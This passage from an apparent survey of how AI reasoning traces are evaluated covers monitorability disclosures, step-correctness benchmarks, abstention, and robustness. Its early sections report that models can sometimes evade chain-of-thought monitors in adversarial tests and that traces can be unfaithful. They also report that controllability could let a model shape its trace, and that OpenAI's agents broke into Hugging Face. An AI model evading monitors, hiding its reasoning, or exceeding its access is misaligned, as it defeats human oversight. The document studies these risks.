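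Trace length doesn't fully explain the scores. In a test with health questions that include a patient's opinion, and in another about destructive actions, Astra scored lower even when its traces were long. The intervention shifted its answers, but the trace gave reasons that seemed independent of it. This is the same pattern as the professor's influence on the coat question, now in a leading model. Oddly, Astra's final answers in the health test acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which is one reason monitors that saw only outputs and actions improved.

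Some differences between the models come from the tests. Sol scored lower than Astra on long traces in a test with impossible coding tasks. OpenAI attributes this to honest traces that looked suspicious because Sol had tried temporary workarounds. In a test about asking for consent, the monitor and the grader sometimes gave different answers about which file operation needed consent. The monitor was also GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at interpreting traces in its own style than Astra's. These problems don't seem large enough to overturn the overall result, but they are a reason not to rely much on the score from any one test.

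The card also bears on the argument from necessity. With its reasoning switched off, Astra could still do a much wider set of tasks than earlier models could, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI says that tests by the UK AI Security Institute also suggest an improvement, and that the length of task the model can do without a trace may have grown about tenfold. If so, Astra needs to reason in writing for fewer tasks. OpenAI concludes that both Astra's need to put its reasoning into words and its tendency to do so seem to have decreased. Both of Korbak and colleagues' reasons for expecting informative traces have therefore become weaker.

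OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its trace, such as writing only in lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of its traces of that length, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Developers treat a rise in controllability as an early warning, because a model that can shape its trace on request might be able to shape it for other purposes.

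The warning is indirect because, as Davies and Bearman stress, a model may have this ability and not use it to mislead. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the type of instruction and test. OpenAI is still looking for the cause of the rise, but is fairly confident that it wasn't grading the traces directly or a change in architecture. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports said that Astra uses a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning without text, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

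Davies and Bearman quote the main findings from the other two developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly more controllable than Claude Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Its recent cards also include a score for unfaithful thinking, which still occurs across its models, though the more powerful ones have been improving. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but calls its traces legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. It finds Argon no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for trace length.

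OpenAI reports that in adversarial tests Astra can sometimes evade a monitor, but less easily on tasks that need written reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the commentator thezvi, reports the same of Argon.

All three developers report that at least one aspect of monitoring has become harder. Their reports don't show which developer's traces are now the most useful, because each chose its own tests, monitors and definitions.

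### Five things to disclose

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report the same kinds of information for every model. They treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions, with an indicator for each. The last column gives the results of their audit of public disclosures up to mid-October 2026. The results were the same for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Audit |
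|---|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and complex reasoning needs it | Outside access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified third parties | Partial |
| People can read it | Naturalness | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, from a language model calibrated against human ratings | Partial |
| It reflects the computation | Faithfulness | Results of cue tests, trace interventions and paraphrasing, before and after post-training | Partial |
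| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that get past the monitor in standard scenarios | Partial |
| The trace adds to what the actions show | Uplift | Monitor performance with actions only, trace only and both | Full |

Because the conditions are ordered, if several indicators get worse together, the one for the earliest condition shows where monitoring first failed. For Astra, that would be the first condition, since the model can now do more without a trace.

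Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on how informative each would be, whether a method exists, whether outsiders could verify the result, and how practical and acceptable it would be for developers. One author assigned the scores and another reviewed them, with advice from about ten researchers. Only the ends of the scale are defined, so Davies and Bearman treat close rankings as only indicative.

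No developer reports all five indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that doing so is feasible, because at least one developer has reported each indicator. But only uplift earned full marks, so their audit shows that developers can report something on each indicator, not that they can report all of them fully. A partial mark typically means that a developer covered a single method or domain, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Even the uplift results are hard to compare, because the developers used different tasks, conditions and metrics.

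The proposal would only partly fix this. Davies and Bearman let developers choose the evaluation, so that methods can improve and companies have less opportunity to train for a particular test. But results from different tests would still be hard to compare, which is one of their complaints about current practice. They recommend that the audit be repeated with deeper access, by evaluators working inside the companies or by an independent verification organisation. Either could run the same tests on every model.

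The indicators also don't cover whether a monitor is running on all the relevant activity, which Davies and Bearman treat as a separate question. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its trace monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running, so a developer could have reported good results on all five indicators and still missed the attack.

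## Whether the steps are correct

A monitor can catch a plan to cheat even when the reasoning behind the plan is poor, but people who want to use a model's answer or learn from its working need the steps to be right. Correctness is in one respect easier to check than faithfulness, because the checker needs only the question and the trace, not knowledge of how the model reached its answer. However, strong models write long traces whose mistakes are hard to spot.

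### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier group the standards that researchers apply to steps under four criteria:

- Factuality: the step agrees with the question and with any documents that came with it.
- Validity: the inference or calculation in the step contains no error.
- Coherence: the earlier steps provide everything that the step relies on.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct answer.

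In this invented problem, a baker makes 5 trays of 12 rolls and sells 42. How many are left? A sound trace needs only two steps: "5 trays of 12 rolls make 60 rolls. 60 − 42 = 18, so 18 rolls are left." The table shows what happens when an experimenter plants different faults in this trace.

| Planted fault | Factuality | Validity | Coherence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trace begins "6 trays of 12 rolls make 72 rolls" | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
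| The trace begins "5 trays of 12 rolls make 50 rolls" | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The opening step is missing, so the trace begins "60 − 42 = 18" | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| An extra step says "42 rolls are three and a half dozen" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The 72 is calculated correctly, but from a misread number. When the opening step is missing, the subtraction is still valid because 60 follows from the question, but the reader has to work out where the 60 came from. Lee and Hockenmaier admit that coherence is partly subjective. For example, two groups of annotators disagreed about whether a trace needs to state that a thing contains one of its parts.

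A step's utility can mean either progress along a known solution or the chance of reaching the correct answer from that step. Suppose a model continues from "50 rolls" ten times, and in six of those attempts it corrects the error and reaches the correct answer, 18. The step then has a value of 0.6 in the second sense, although it is invalid and makes no progress.

A tool that is good at judging one criterion may be poor at judging another. In Lee and Hockenmaier's reanalysis of published scores, success at judging validity correlated strongly with success at judging coherence, but only weakly with success at judging factuality. A single score for "step quality" can therefore hide which kind of fault a tool misses.

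### How researchers check steps

Human labels are the usual reference for the other methods. The best-known collection is PRM800K (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), which labels the steps in solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Lightman and colleagues used such labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step and is typically a language model with a small extra output layer. Uesato and colleagues had earlier distinguished PRMs from outcome reward models, which give the whole response one score. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, Lightman and colleagues found the stepwise scores more reliable. The survey describes such reward models as crucial to building reasoning models until DeepSeek-R1 showed how much could be achieved by simply checking the final answer.

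Labelling is slow because someone with the right expertise has to read every step. Developers can avoid this by estimating a step's utility instead, which means letting a model finish the solution many times from that step and counting how often it reaches the known answer. But a PRM trained on such counts would learn to give the "50 rolls" step a fairly good score. Lee and Hockenmaier report that, with the same base model, PRMs trained on utility are much worse at finding invalid steps than PRMs trained on validity labels. The strongest results came from training data that scored well on both validity and utility.

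Once trained, process reward models (PRMs) need little computation, but they can fail on unfamiliar problems. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several generalised poorly to harder mathematics. It also describes ThinkPRM, which writes out a check of each step and needs far fewer step labels for training.

A general-purpose model can act as the judge without special training, though running a large one over long traces is expensive. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested a judge on 200 fairly easy mathematics traces. The judge found the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong in 85 of the 100 faulty traces and cleared 97 of the 100 sound ones.

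Judges may be less reliable when the final answer is right. In a study for *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a judge flagged 15 steps in responses with correct answers, but an expert found real errors in only 7. A program that checked the arithmetic was much more precise, and 171 of its 189 flags were real errors. But it couldn't detect other kinds of error, and the program and the judge together caught 36% of the flawed steps in those responses.

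The baker's problem shows the same limit, since a calculator would catch "5 trays of 12 rolls make 50 rolls" but miss the other three faults. Nwadike and colleagues recommend explicit checks wherever possible, including proof checkers for formal proofs and replays of an agent's tool calls. These checks take little compute, but someone must first translate the problem into a form a program can handle, and a mistake in that translation can go unnoticed, as it can in Faithful CoT.

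### Scores on step-error benchmarks

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes ProcessBench, which contains traces from four sets of mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and labels the first wrong step in each faulty trace. Lee and Hockenmaier use ProcessBench to show why steps need checking. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, 51.8% of the traces with correct answers were invalid.

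That figure is different from the share of faulty traces that still reach the correct answer. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, the judge located an error in 2,017 traces from four small models, and 231 of those traces (11%) had still reached the correct answer. The two percentages also come from different problems and models, so they don't conflict.

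*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a harder test that uses leading models' solutions to recent, mostly open-ended olympiad questions. It also counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong. If the baker's trace began with 72 rolls, *Hard2Verify* would count the correct subtraction "72 − 42 = 30" as a second error, whereas ProcessBench would record only the misreading.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a *Hard2Verify* solution in which the rest of one case depends on a false claim about the roots of $r^k + r^{k-1} + \cdots + r - k = 0$. The claim is that every root except 1 has an absolute value below 1, but for $k = 2$ the left side factorises as $(r-1)(r+2)$, so $-2$ is also a root. The error is easy to miss because the solution's argument correctly rules out other roots of absolute value exactly 1, but it does not rule out roots of larger absolute value.

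The usual score on this benchmark is balanced F1:

$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2RS}{R+S},$$

where $R$ is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags and $S$ is the share of correct steps that it clears. A judge that flagged half the steps at random would score 50 on a scale of 100.

*Reasoning Jury* gives these results for single models, all with the same prompt:

| Judge | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
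| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model | 69.4 |
| The strongest PRMs in *Hard2Verify*'s own tests | about 35–60 |

Some of the process reward models (PRMs) did no better than flagging steps at random. Opus 4.6 was correct on 81.7% of the steps it flagged, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps. If such a judge flags nothing in a long trace, that is therefore weak evidence that the trace is sound.

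Combining judgements helps. In *Reasoning Jury*, three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b judged each solution separately, then debated or merged their findings. They beat Opus, Sonnet and Gemini by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of Opus's cost. That result would still put them slightly below GPT-5.4.

The scores measure whether a judge flags the right steps, not whether it explains the errors correctly. In a partial test of the explanations, a model retried 877 competition solutions that the jury had flagged. The model got 71.2% right when told only where the faults were, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong.

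These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may be better judges, but a newer version isn't always better. *Hard2Verify* reported a score of 85.8 for GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 scored about the same, 85.3, with the benchmark's original prompt.

### Validity as evidence that a model can reason

Nwadike and colleagues argue that validity supports claims about reasoning ability more directly than faithfulness does. A correct answer can come from memory, a shortcut or a sound derivation. A faithful trace shows what the model relied on, which may be a bad argument, such as one that assumes a cut and a rise of the same percentage cancel out. Only a checked argument can show that the model can construct a sound one. Nwadike and colleagues therefore rank a correct answer alone as the weakest evidence, an unchecked trace as slightly better, and a checked trace as the strongest.

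They propose two measures. Let $s_j$ be the share of the steps in trace $j$ that pass the check, and $N$ the number of traces. The step validity rate and the verified solution rate are

$$\text{SVR} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_N}{N}, \qquad \text{VSR} = \frac{\text{number of traces with } s_j = 1}{N}.$$

SVR averages over steps, while VSR counts only traces with no faulty step. If each step in a 50-step trace independently has a 99% chance of being valid, SVR is 99% but VSR is only about 61%.

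*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) shows that models with similar success rates can make very different numbers of errors along the way. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 84% to 89% of a set of scientific tasks, but Claude made 30 times as many errors as GPT-5.4. Two-thirds of Claude's errors were tool misuse, while most of GPT-5.4's were reasoning errors, so the totals alone don't show which model reasons better.

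The main objection to relying on validity is that a valid trace may have nothing to do with the answer. The coat calculation that concealed the professor's influence would score 100% on both measures, although it had no effect on the answer. The trace shows that the model can write a correct calculation, but not that it uses such calculations to choose its answers. Knowing whether it uses them is more important for predicting what it will do when a hint is wrong. Nwadike and colleagues accept that a valid trace may not affect the answer, and recommend also testing faithfulness whenever possible.

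Memorised solutions are another problem, since a model can reproduce a valid proof without working anything out, so Nwadike and colleagues want benchmarks to generate new problems. Their VSR also fits poorly with their definition of reasoning as a search that adapts as it goes, because a model that notices and corrects a mistake still gets zero for the whole trace. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing measures generally handle such self-correction badly.

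The argument for checking that the steps are valid is strongest when the user wants the derivation itself, as with a proof. When the user wants only a short answer, a claim that the model reasoned its way there needs evidence that the steps are valid and that the answer depends on them.

### Invented facts

Checking a step against the question won't reveal a false claim about something the question doesn't mention. Hallucinations are often claims of this kind, and a reasoning model can make them more convincing by including them in an orderly argument.

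Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that reasoning models do better on complex tasks but can hallucinate more than other models on simple ones. Studies they cite, by Li and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues, found that reasoning models hallucinated more often on tests of factual recall, such as SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and on older hallucination benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with images.

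One proposed cause of hallucination is the length of the reasoning trace. Lu and colleagues found hallucinations more often in longer traces, and Liu and colleagues found that models relied less on the image and more on their expectations about language as their traces grew. However, a model may write more because it doesn't know the answer, so the correlation doesn't show that length causes hallucination.

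The other proposed cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a model with a 5% chance of guessing right gets 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". If "I don't know" got 0.3 instead, guessing would have a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right was above 30%. Song and colleagues similarly changed the reward to encourage "I don't know" on unanswerable questions. According to the survey, this reduced hallucinations without harming performance on solvable problems.

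Outcome rewards can't fully explain the hallucinations. According to the survey, Yao and colleagues found severe hallucination both in models trained only on supervised examples and in models trained only with reinforcement learning, while combining the two improved results on factual questions. The finding that reasoning models hallucinate more may therefore apply to certain training recipes more than to reasoning models as a class. The survey stops in June 2025, and it remains unclear whether current reasoning models still invent more on simple factual questions than comparable models without reasoning. The newer results below concern a related failure, answering when no good answer is available.

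### Questions that have no answer

If a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog, prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight, a good response would ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce abstention, which includes saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises, missing details, no known answer, or answers that have changed since the model's training. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

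Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the chat models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Raising the thinking limit of one of the reasoning models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention did not improve on one mathematics set and worsened on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed across reasoning-effort settings.

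The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because one of the reasoning models was a distilled model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The Tülu 3 models provide more direct evidence, because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, and abstention declined after the RLVR stage. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

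The traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out, so a user who saw only the answer would miss the warning. Some models invented the missing details and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting doubts in the trace as abstentions also caused more false alarms, since some models are trained to question themselves constantly. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

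Training may also help, as *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) claims in its title. This would fit Kirichenko and colleagues' results with longer thinking.

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones behave very differently from one another. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question included an option to abstain and was asked twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. The last column below gives approximate values calculated from the published rates.

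| Model | Abstains, correct answer present | Abstains, correct answer removed | Correct when it answers and the answer is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
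| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct answer is listed. This is a harsh way to score Astra, which seldom answered but was nearly always right when it did. A model that hasn't learned an obscure result about the Arctic should arguably abstain whether or not the answer is listed.

Sol chose the correct option in about 58% of runs, but when that option was removed, it abstained in only 2%. Even Astra, which chose correctly in about 34% of all runs, abstained only 11 percentage points more often after the correct option was removed. Both models seem to have chosen a wrong option in many cases where they had earlier chosen the correct one. However, some of the earlier correct choices were probably guesses, and no expert checked the machine-written questions.

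*EarthRecord* (2026), which tests agents that analyse satellite images, reports more encouraging results. On 12 questions without enough evidence for an answer, each asked three times, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained in 35 of 36 runs and Astra in all 36. Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5. Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that involved recognising something in the images, usually without having opened one. Opus 5.5 abstained in 4.2% of those runs and GPT-6 Sol in 4.6%.

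So reasoning models no longer consistently fail to abstain. Some still answer almost everything, while others give up on questions they could have investigated. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training, but neither of these newer studies does, so they can't show whether that training still makes abstention worse.

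## Whether answers hold when the question or the sample changes

A single response can show that a model solved a problem, but not whether it would solve it again. Researchers therefore ask more than once and check the model's consistency. Consistency can mean agreement among repeated samples, among answers to equivalent questions, or between the model's descriptions of itself and its behavior.

A model can be consistent in one of these ways and not in another. Suppose a model answers B to the coat question in ten runs out of ten, but A in all ten when the question has the shop raise the price before cutting it. Its answers agree across repeated runs but differ between two equivalent questions. If the model also says that the order of the price changes never affects its answers, its description of itself is wrong.

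### Voting among repeated samples

The best-known use of repeated samples is self-consistency voting, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (who did not write the survey) introduced in 2022. The model writes several traces for the same question, and a program takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that voting over 40 traces raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

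Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each sample is right with probability $p$. A majority of five samples is then right with probability

$$P_5 = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

If each independent sample has a chance $p$ of being right, a majority vote over five samples raises the chance of a right answer to 0.84 when $p$ is 0.7, but lowers it to 0.32 when $p$ is 0.4. More samples push the chance further towards 1 or 0, so voting makes the model's most likely answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. This helps in arithmetic, where slips produce many different numbers.

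Samples from one model can agree on a wrong answer because they share the model's misconceptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources. In Mehta's example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The correct answer is $10, but five samples give $10, $12, $12, $12 and $10, so the majority vote returns $12.

Mehta mainly asked whether voting makes reasoning more faithful. Voting could filter out unfaithful traces if their answers vary from run to run. But if those traces come from a strong initial bias toward one answer, they might all give that answer and win the vote. Mehta tested four models on 100 GSM8K problems, with 1, 5 and 20 traces per problem. Each model also answered every problem without reasoning, and Mehta counted a trace as faithful if its answer differed from this direct answer.

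| Model | Accuracy with 1 / 5 / 20 traces | Faithfulness score with 1 / 5 / 20 traces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% / 90% / 86% | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% / 74.3% / 74.3% | 0.27 / 0.89 / 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% / 99% / 98% | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% / 86% / 83% | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several traces. The design can't support either conclusion. The model writes each trace from the same prompt whether Mehta collects one or 20, and each trace gets its own score, so the average score should stay about the same. A vote taken afterwards can't change that average. Claude also writes each trace without seeing the others, so it can't have second-guessed itself.

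Claude's figures also conflict with one another. With one trace, 78% of its answers were right and 27% differed from the direct answer, so the direct answer was right on at least 51% of the problems. If the traces in the five-trace condition were equally accurate, a score of 0.89 means the direct answer was right on at most 33%. These two rates should be similar, because both direct answers came from the same prompt with randomness set to zero. Some results were probably missing too, since 74.3% can't be a share of 100 problems. The jump most likely comes from a fault in collecting or reading the answers.

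For the other three models, the score moved by at most 0.10. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that voting changes faithfulness. A better test would compare the traces that supported the winning answer with those that did not.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, use "self-consistency" for something much broader than voting. They argue that standard training misses some faults because it scores each response separately. For example, a model that defers to users' beliefs may give responses that each look reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone compares its responses to users with different beliefs.

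They propose scoring responses in groups. For two related prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, a function $\phi$ equals 0 if the responses are related as they should be and −1 if they are not. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the usual objective for a model with weights $\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

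Sometimes the responses should be the same, as when the prompts differ only in which option a professor favours, which Pres and colleagues call invariance. They use equivariance for cases where the response should change in a predictable way. If an experimenter swaps options A and B in the coat question, the model should change its letter but keep its answer. Similarly, "yes" should become "no" in the reversed comparisons that Arcuschin and colleagues used.

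The proposal also covers how a model describes itself. Suppose a model describes its answers as unaffected by users' opinions when they are affected. A developer can train the model to describe this influence accurately, which makes it more honest but no harder to sway, or train it to give answers that don't depend on users' opinions.

An advantage of many of these relations is that they can be checked without knowing the right answer. This is also their main weakness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version scores as fully consistent. Training for agreement should help where the model is usually right, but where it is usually wrong, it may spread the error to the remaining versions. Pres and colleagues recognise that a model could also avoid contradicting itself by saying nothing definite, so they would combine consistency with rewards for helpful and specific answers.

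They also answer the objection that someone still has to define $\phi$ for every kind of relation. They argue that a language model can act as the judge, because judging whether two responses agree is much easier than writing a correct one. Their case rests on earlier studies, not all encouraging. They cite Africa and Mani, who found in controlled experiments that consistency training can make models more sycophantic. They also acknowledge that strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it.

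### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

Robustness tests change the question. If the coat is described as blue, the right answer to the coat question is still B. But if the shop raises the reduced price by 20% of the original price, the final price is 80 + 20 = 100, and the right answer becomes A. A model that ignored both changes would pass the first test and fail the second, so a good result on one kind of test is little evidence of a good result on the other.

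Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, both with a different answer from the original. The simple version can be solved by the original method, while the hard version looks almost as similar to the original but needs another method. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple versions and 78.5% of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%.

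One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a specific order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first speaker sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The right answer is 1/36 because the second speaker must also be the one in the middle, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the condition as the original one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues call such errors a form of memorisation, in which a model applies a familiar method without checking that it still fits. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, they estimate that such memorisation accounts for 40% of o1-mini's errors.

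The drop was much larger in a test with easier problems. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, which has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems in Chinese. Each pair consists of an original problem and an altered version, and most of the originals are classic elementary-school puzzles. In one original, the task is to work out when two cars driving towards each other will meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

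| Model | Original text problems | Altered text problems | Altered, with instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no long thinking | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

A model might reasonably take an odd condition for a typo and answer the question it thinks the user meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average gap between scores on the original and altered problems shrank only from 52 to 47 points, so assuming a typo explains little of the gap for most models. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals from 82% to 44%, and Yan and colleagues found that it often made models too strict. For example, they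 refused to say whether a game was fair until someone defined "fair".

*CodeCrash*, by contrast, tests changes that leave the right answer the same. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of short programs, then renamed variables, added code that never runs, and inserted misleading comments, printed messages or hints. In an early version of the study, 17 chat models that answered without reasoning lost an average of 14.0 percentage points when all the structural changes were combined, 13.5 with misleading comments and 11.1 with misleading hints. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average relative loss from 23% to 14%. Reasoning therefore helped models ignore irrelevant changes in code, although long thinking did not clearly help with the altered puzzles in RoR-Bench.

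*PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the same 500 mathematics problems, in four levels of difficulty, in English and 17 other languages. The same model's scores differed by up to 10 points between languages. Reasoning models did better when instructed to think in English than in the language of the question.

All four benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may be far too low for current models. The closest evidence for 2026 models is the Arctic test by Wilcox and colleagues, in which several models rarely abstained even when the correct option was missing. This suggests some recent models still miss important changes to a question, but the test's questions about obscure facts measure knowledge more than reasoning.

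### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose that an experimenter asks four questions in three equivalent versions each.

| Question | Versions answered correctly | Correct in every version? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | No |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | No |

The model gives 9 correct answers out of 12, so its mean accuracy is 75%. But it answers only two of the four questions correctly in every version, so its worst-case accuracy is 50%. With $n$ questions in $m$ versions each, and $c_{ij}$ equal to 1 if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise,

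$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j c_{ij}.$$

Mean accuracy estimates how often an ordinary user will get a right answer, if the versions tested resemble what users write. Worst-case accuracy is more useful when a single failure could do serious harm, when people with the same problem must get the same treatment, or when an attacker can choose the wording. It is also better evidence that a model has mastered a type of problem.

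Worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or fall as an experimenter adds versions of a question. A model that answers each version correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would have a worst-case accuracy of 86% with three versions and 36% with 20, even though wording has no effect on it. A worst-case score therefore needs to be reported with the number of versions and with results from repeated samples of each one, to show how much of the loss comes from chance.

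A model's average score on each version of a set of problems doesn't determine what share of the problems it solves in every version. In *MATH-Perturb*, o1-mini's scores on the three versions have a mean of 89.2%, but the share of problems it solved in all three could be anywhere from 67.7% to 78.5%.

### Reasoning for too long or not long enough

A robust model also has to do the right amount of reasoning. It overthinks when it keeps reasoning after it has what it needs to answer, and underthinks when it stops too early or skips steps it needs. Researchers can't diagnose either from the length of a trace alone, because a hard problem may need a long one. They have to check whether the extra reasoning improved the answer.

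Lam and colleagues provide some evidence. The table shows how reasoning models did on the programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of human-written solutions to coding problems.

| Model | Average tokens, clean program | Average tokens, misleading hint | Accuracy change, misleading hint | Accuracy change, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 240 | 330 | −19.6 points | −12.3 points |
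| o3-mini, high effort | 1,084 | 3,767 | −28.4 points | −5.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 906 | 2,597 | −0.6 points | −2.7 points |
| QwQ-32B | 1,518 | 3,713 | −1.0 points | −4.6 points |

The hints were plausible but wrong statements about what the program does. They more than doubled the length of R1's and QwQ's reasoning but hardly affected accuracy, so they mostly wasted computation. At higher effort, o3-mini lost more accuracy from hints but less from comments, so no single setting was best for both, even for one model on one kind of task. Some of o3-mini's high-effort traces also reached the 20,000-token limit, so a few of its failures may be unfinished answers.

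In 4 of 479 tasks, QwQ produced more than 32,000 tokens. One of these traces is a clear case of overthinking. QwQ worked out the right output early on, but after reaching the hint it expressed doubt about its answer and repeated the calculation many times. It ended by writing "Hmm" over and over for more than 12,000 tokens.

Evidence of underthinking is weaker. When Lam and colleagues added more and more misleading comments to code, QwQ's average trace grew from 1,391 to 1,814 tokens, but the average for Qwen2.5-72B, a chat model told to reason step by step, fell from 295 to 275. They think the chat model sometimes reached a conclusion before analysing the code properly. The errors in RoR-Bench could also come from underthinking, since a model that recognises a puzzle may not check its conditions. But long-thinking models made these errors too, so allowing a model more tokens doesn't ensure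 that it checks the changed sentence.

### What else affects a robustness score

Memorised problems can inflate the score on the original questions. MATH has a training part and a test part. In *MATH-Perturb*, MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the originals from the training part but only 5.2% of those from the test part. On the simple versions, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively. It had probably memorised specific training problems, so its fall from 32.3% to 7.3% shows that the first score was inflated, not that changing a few numbers made the problems much harder.

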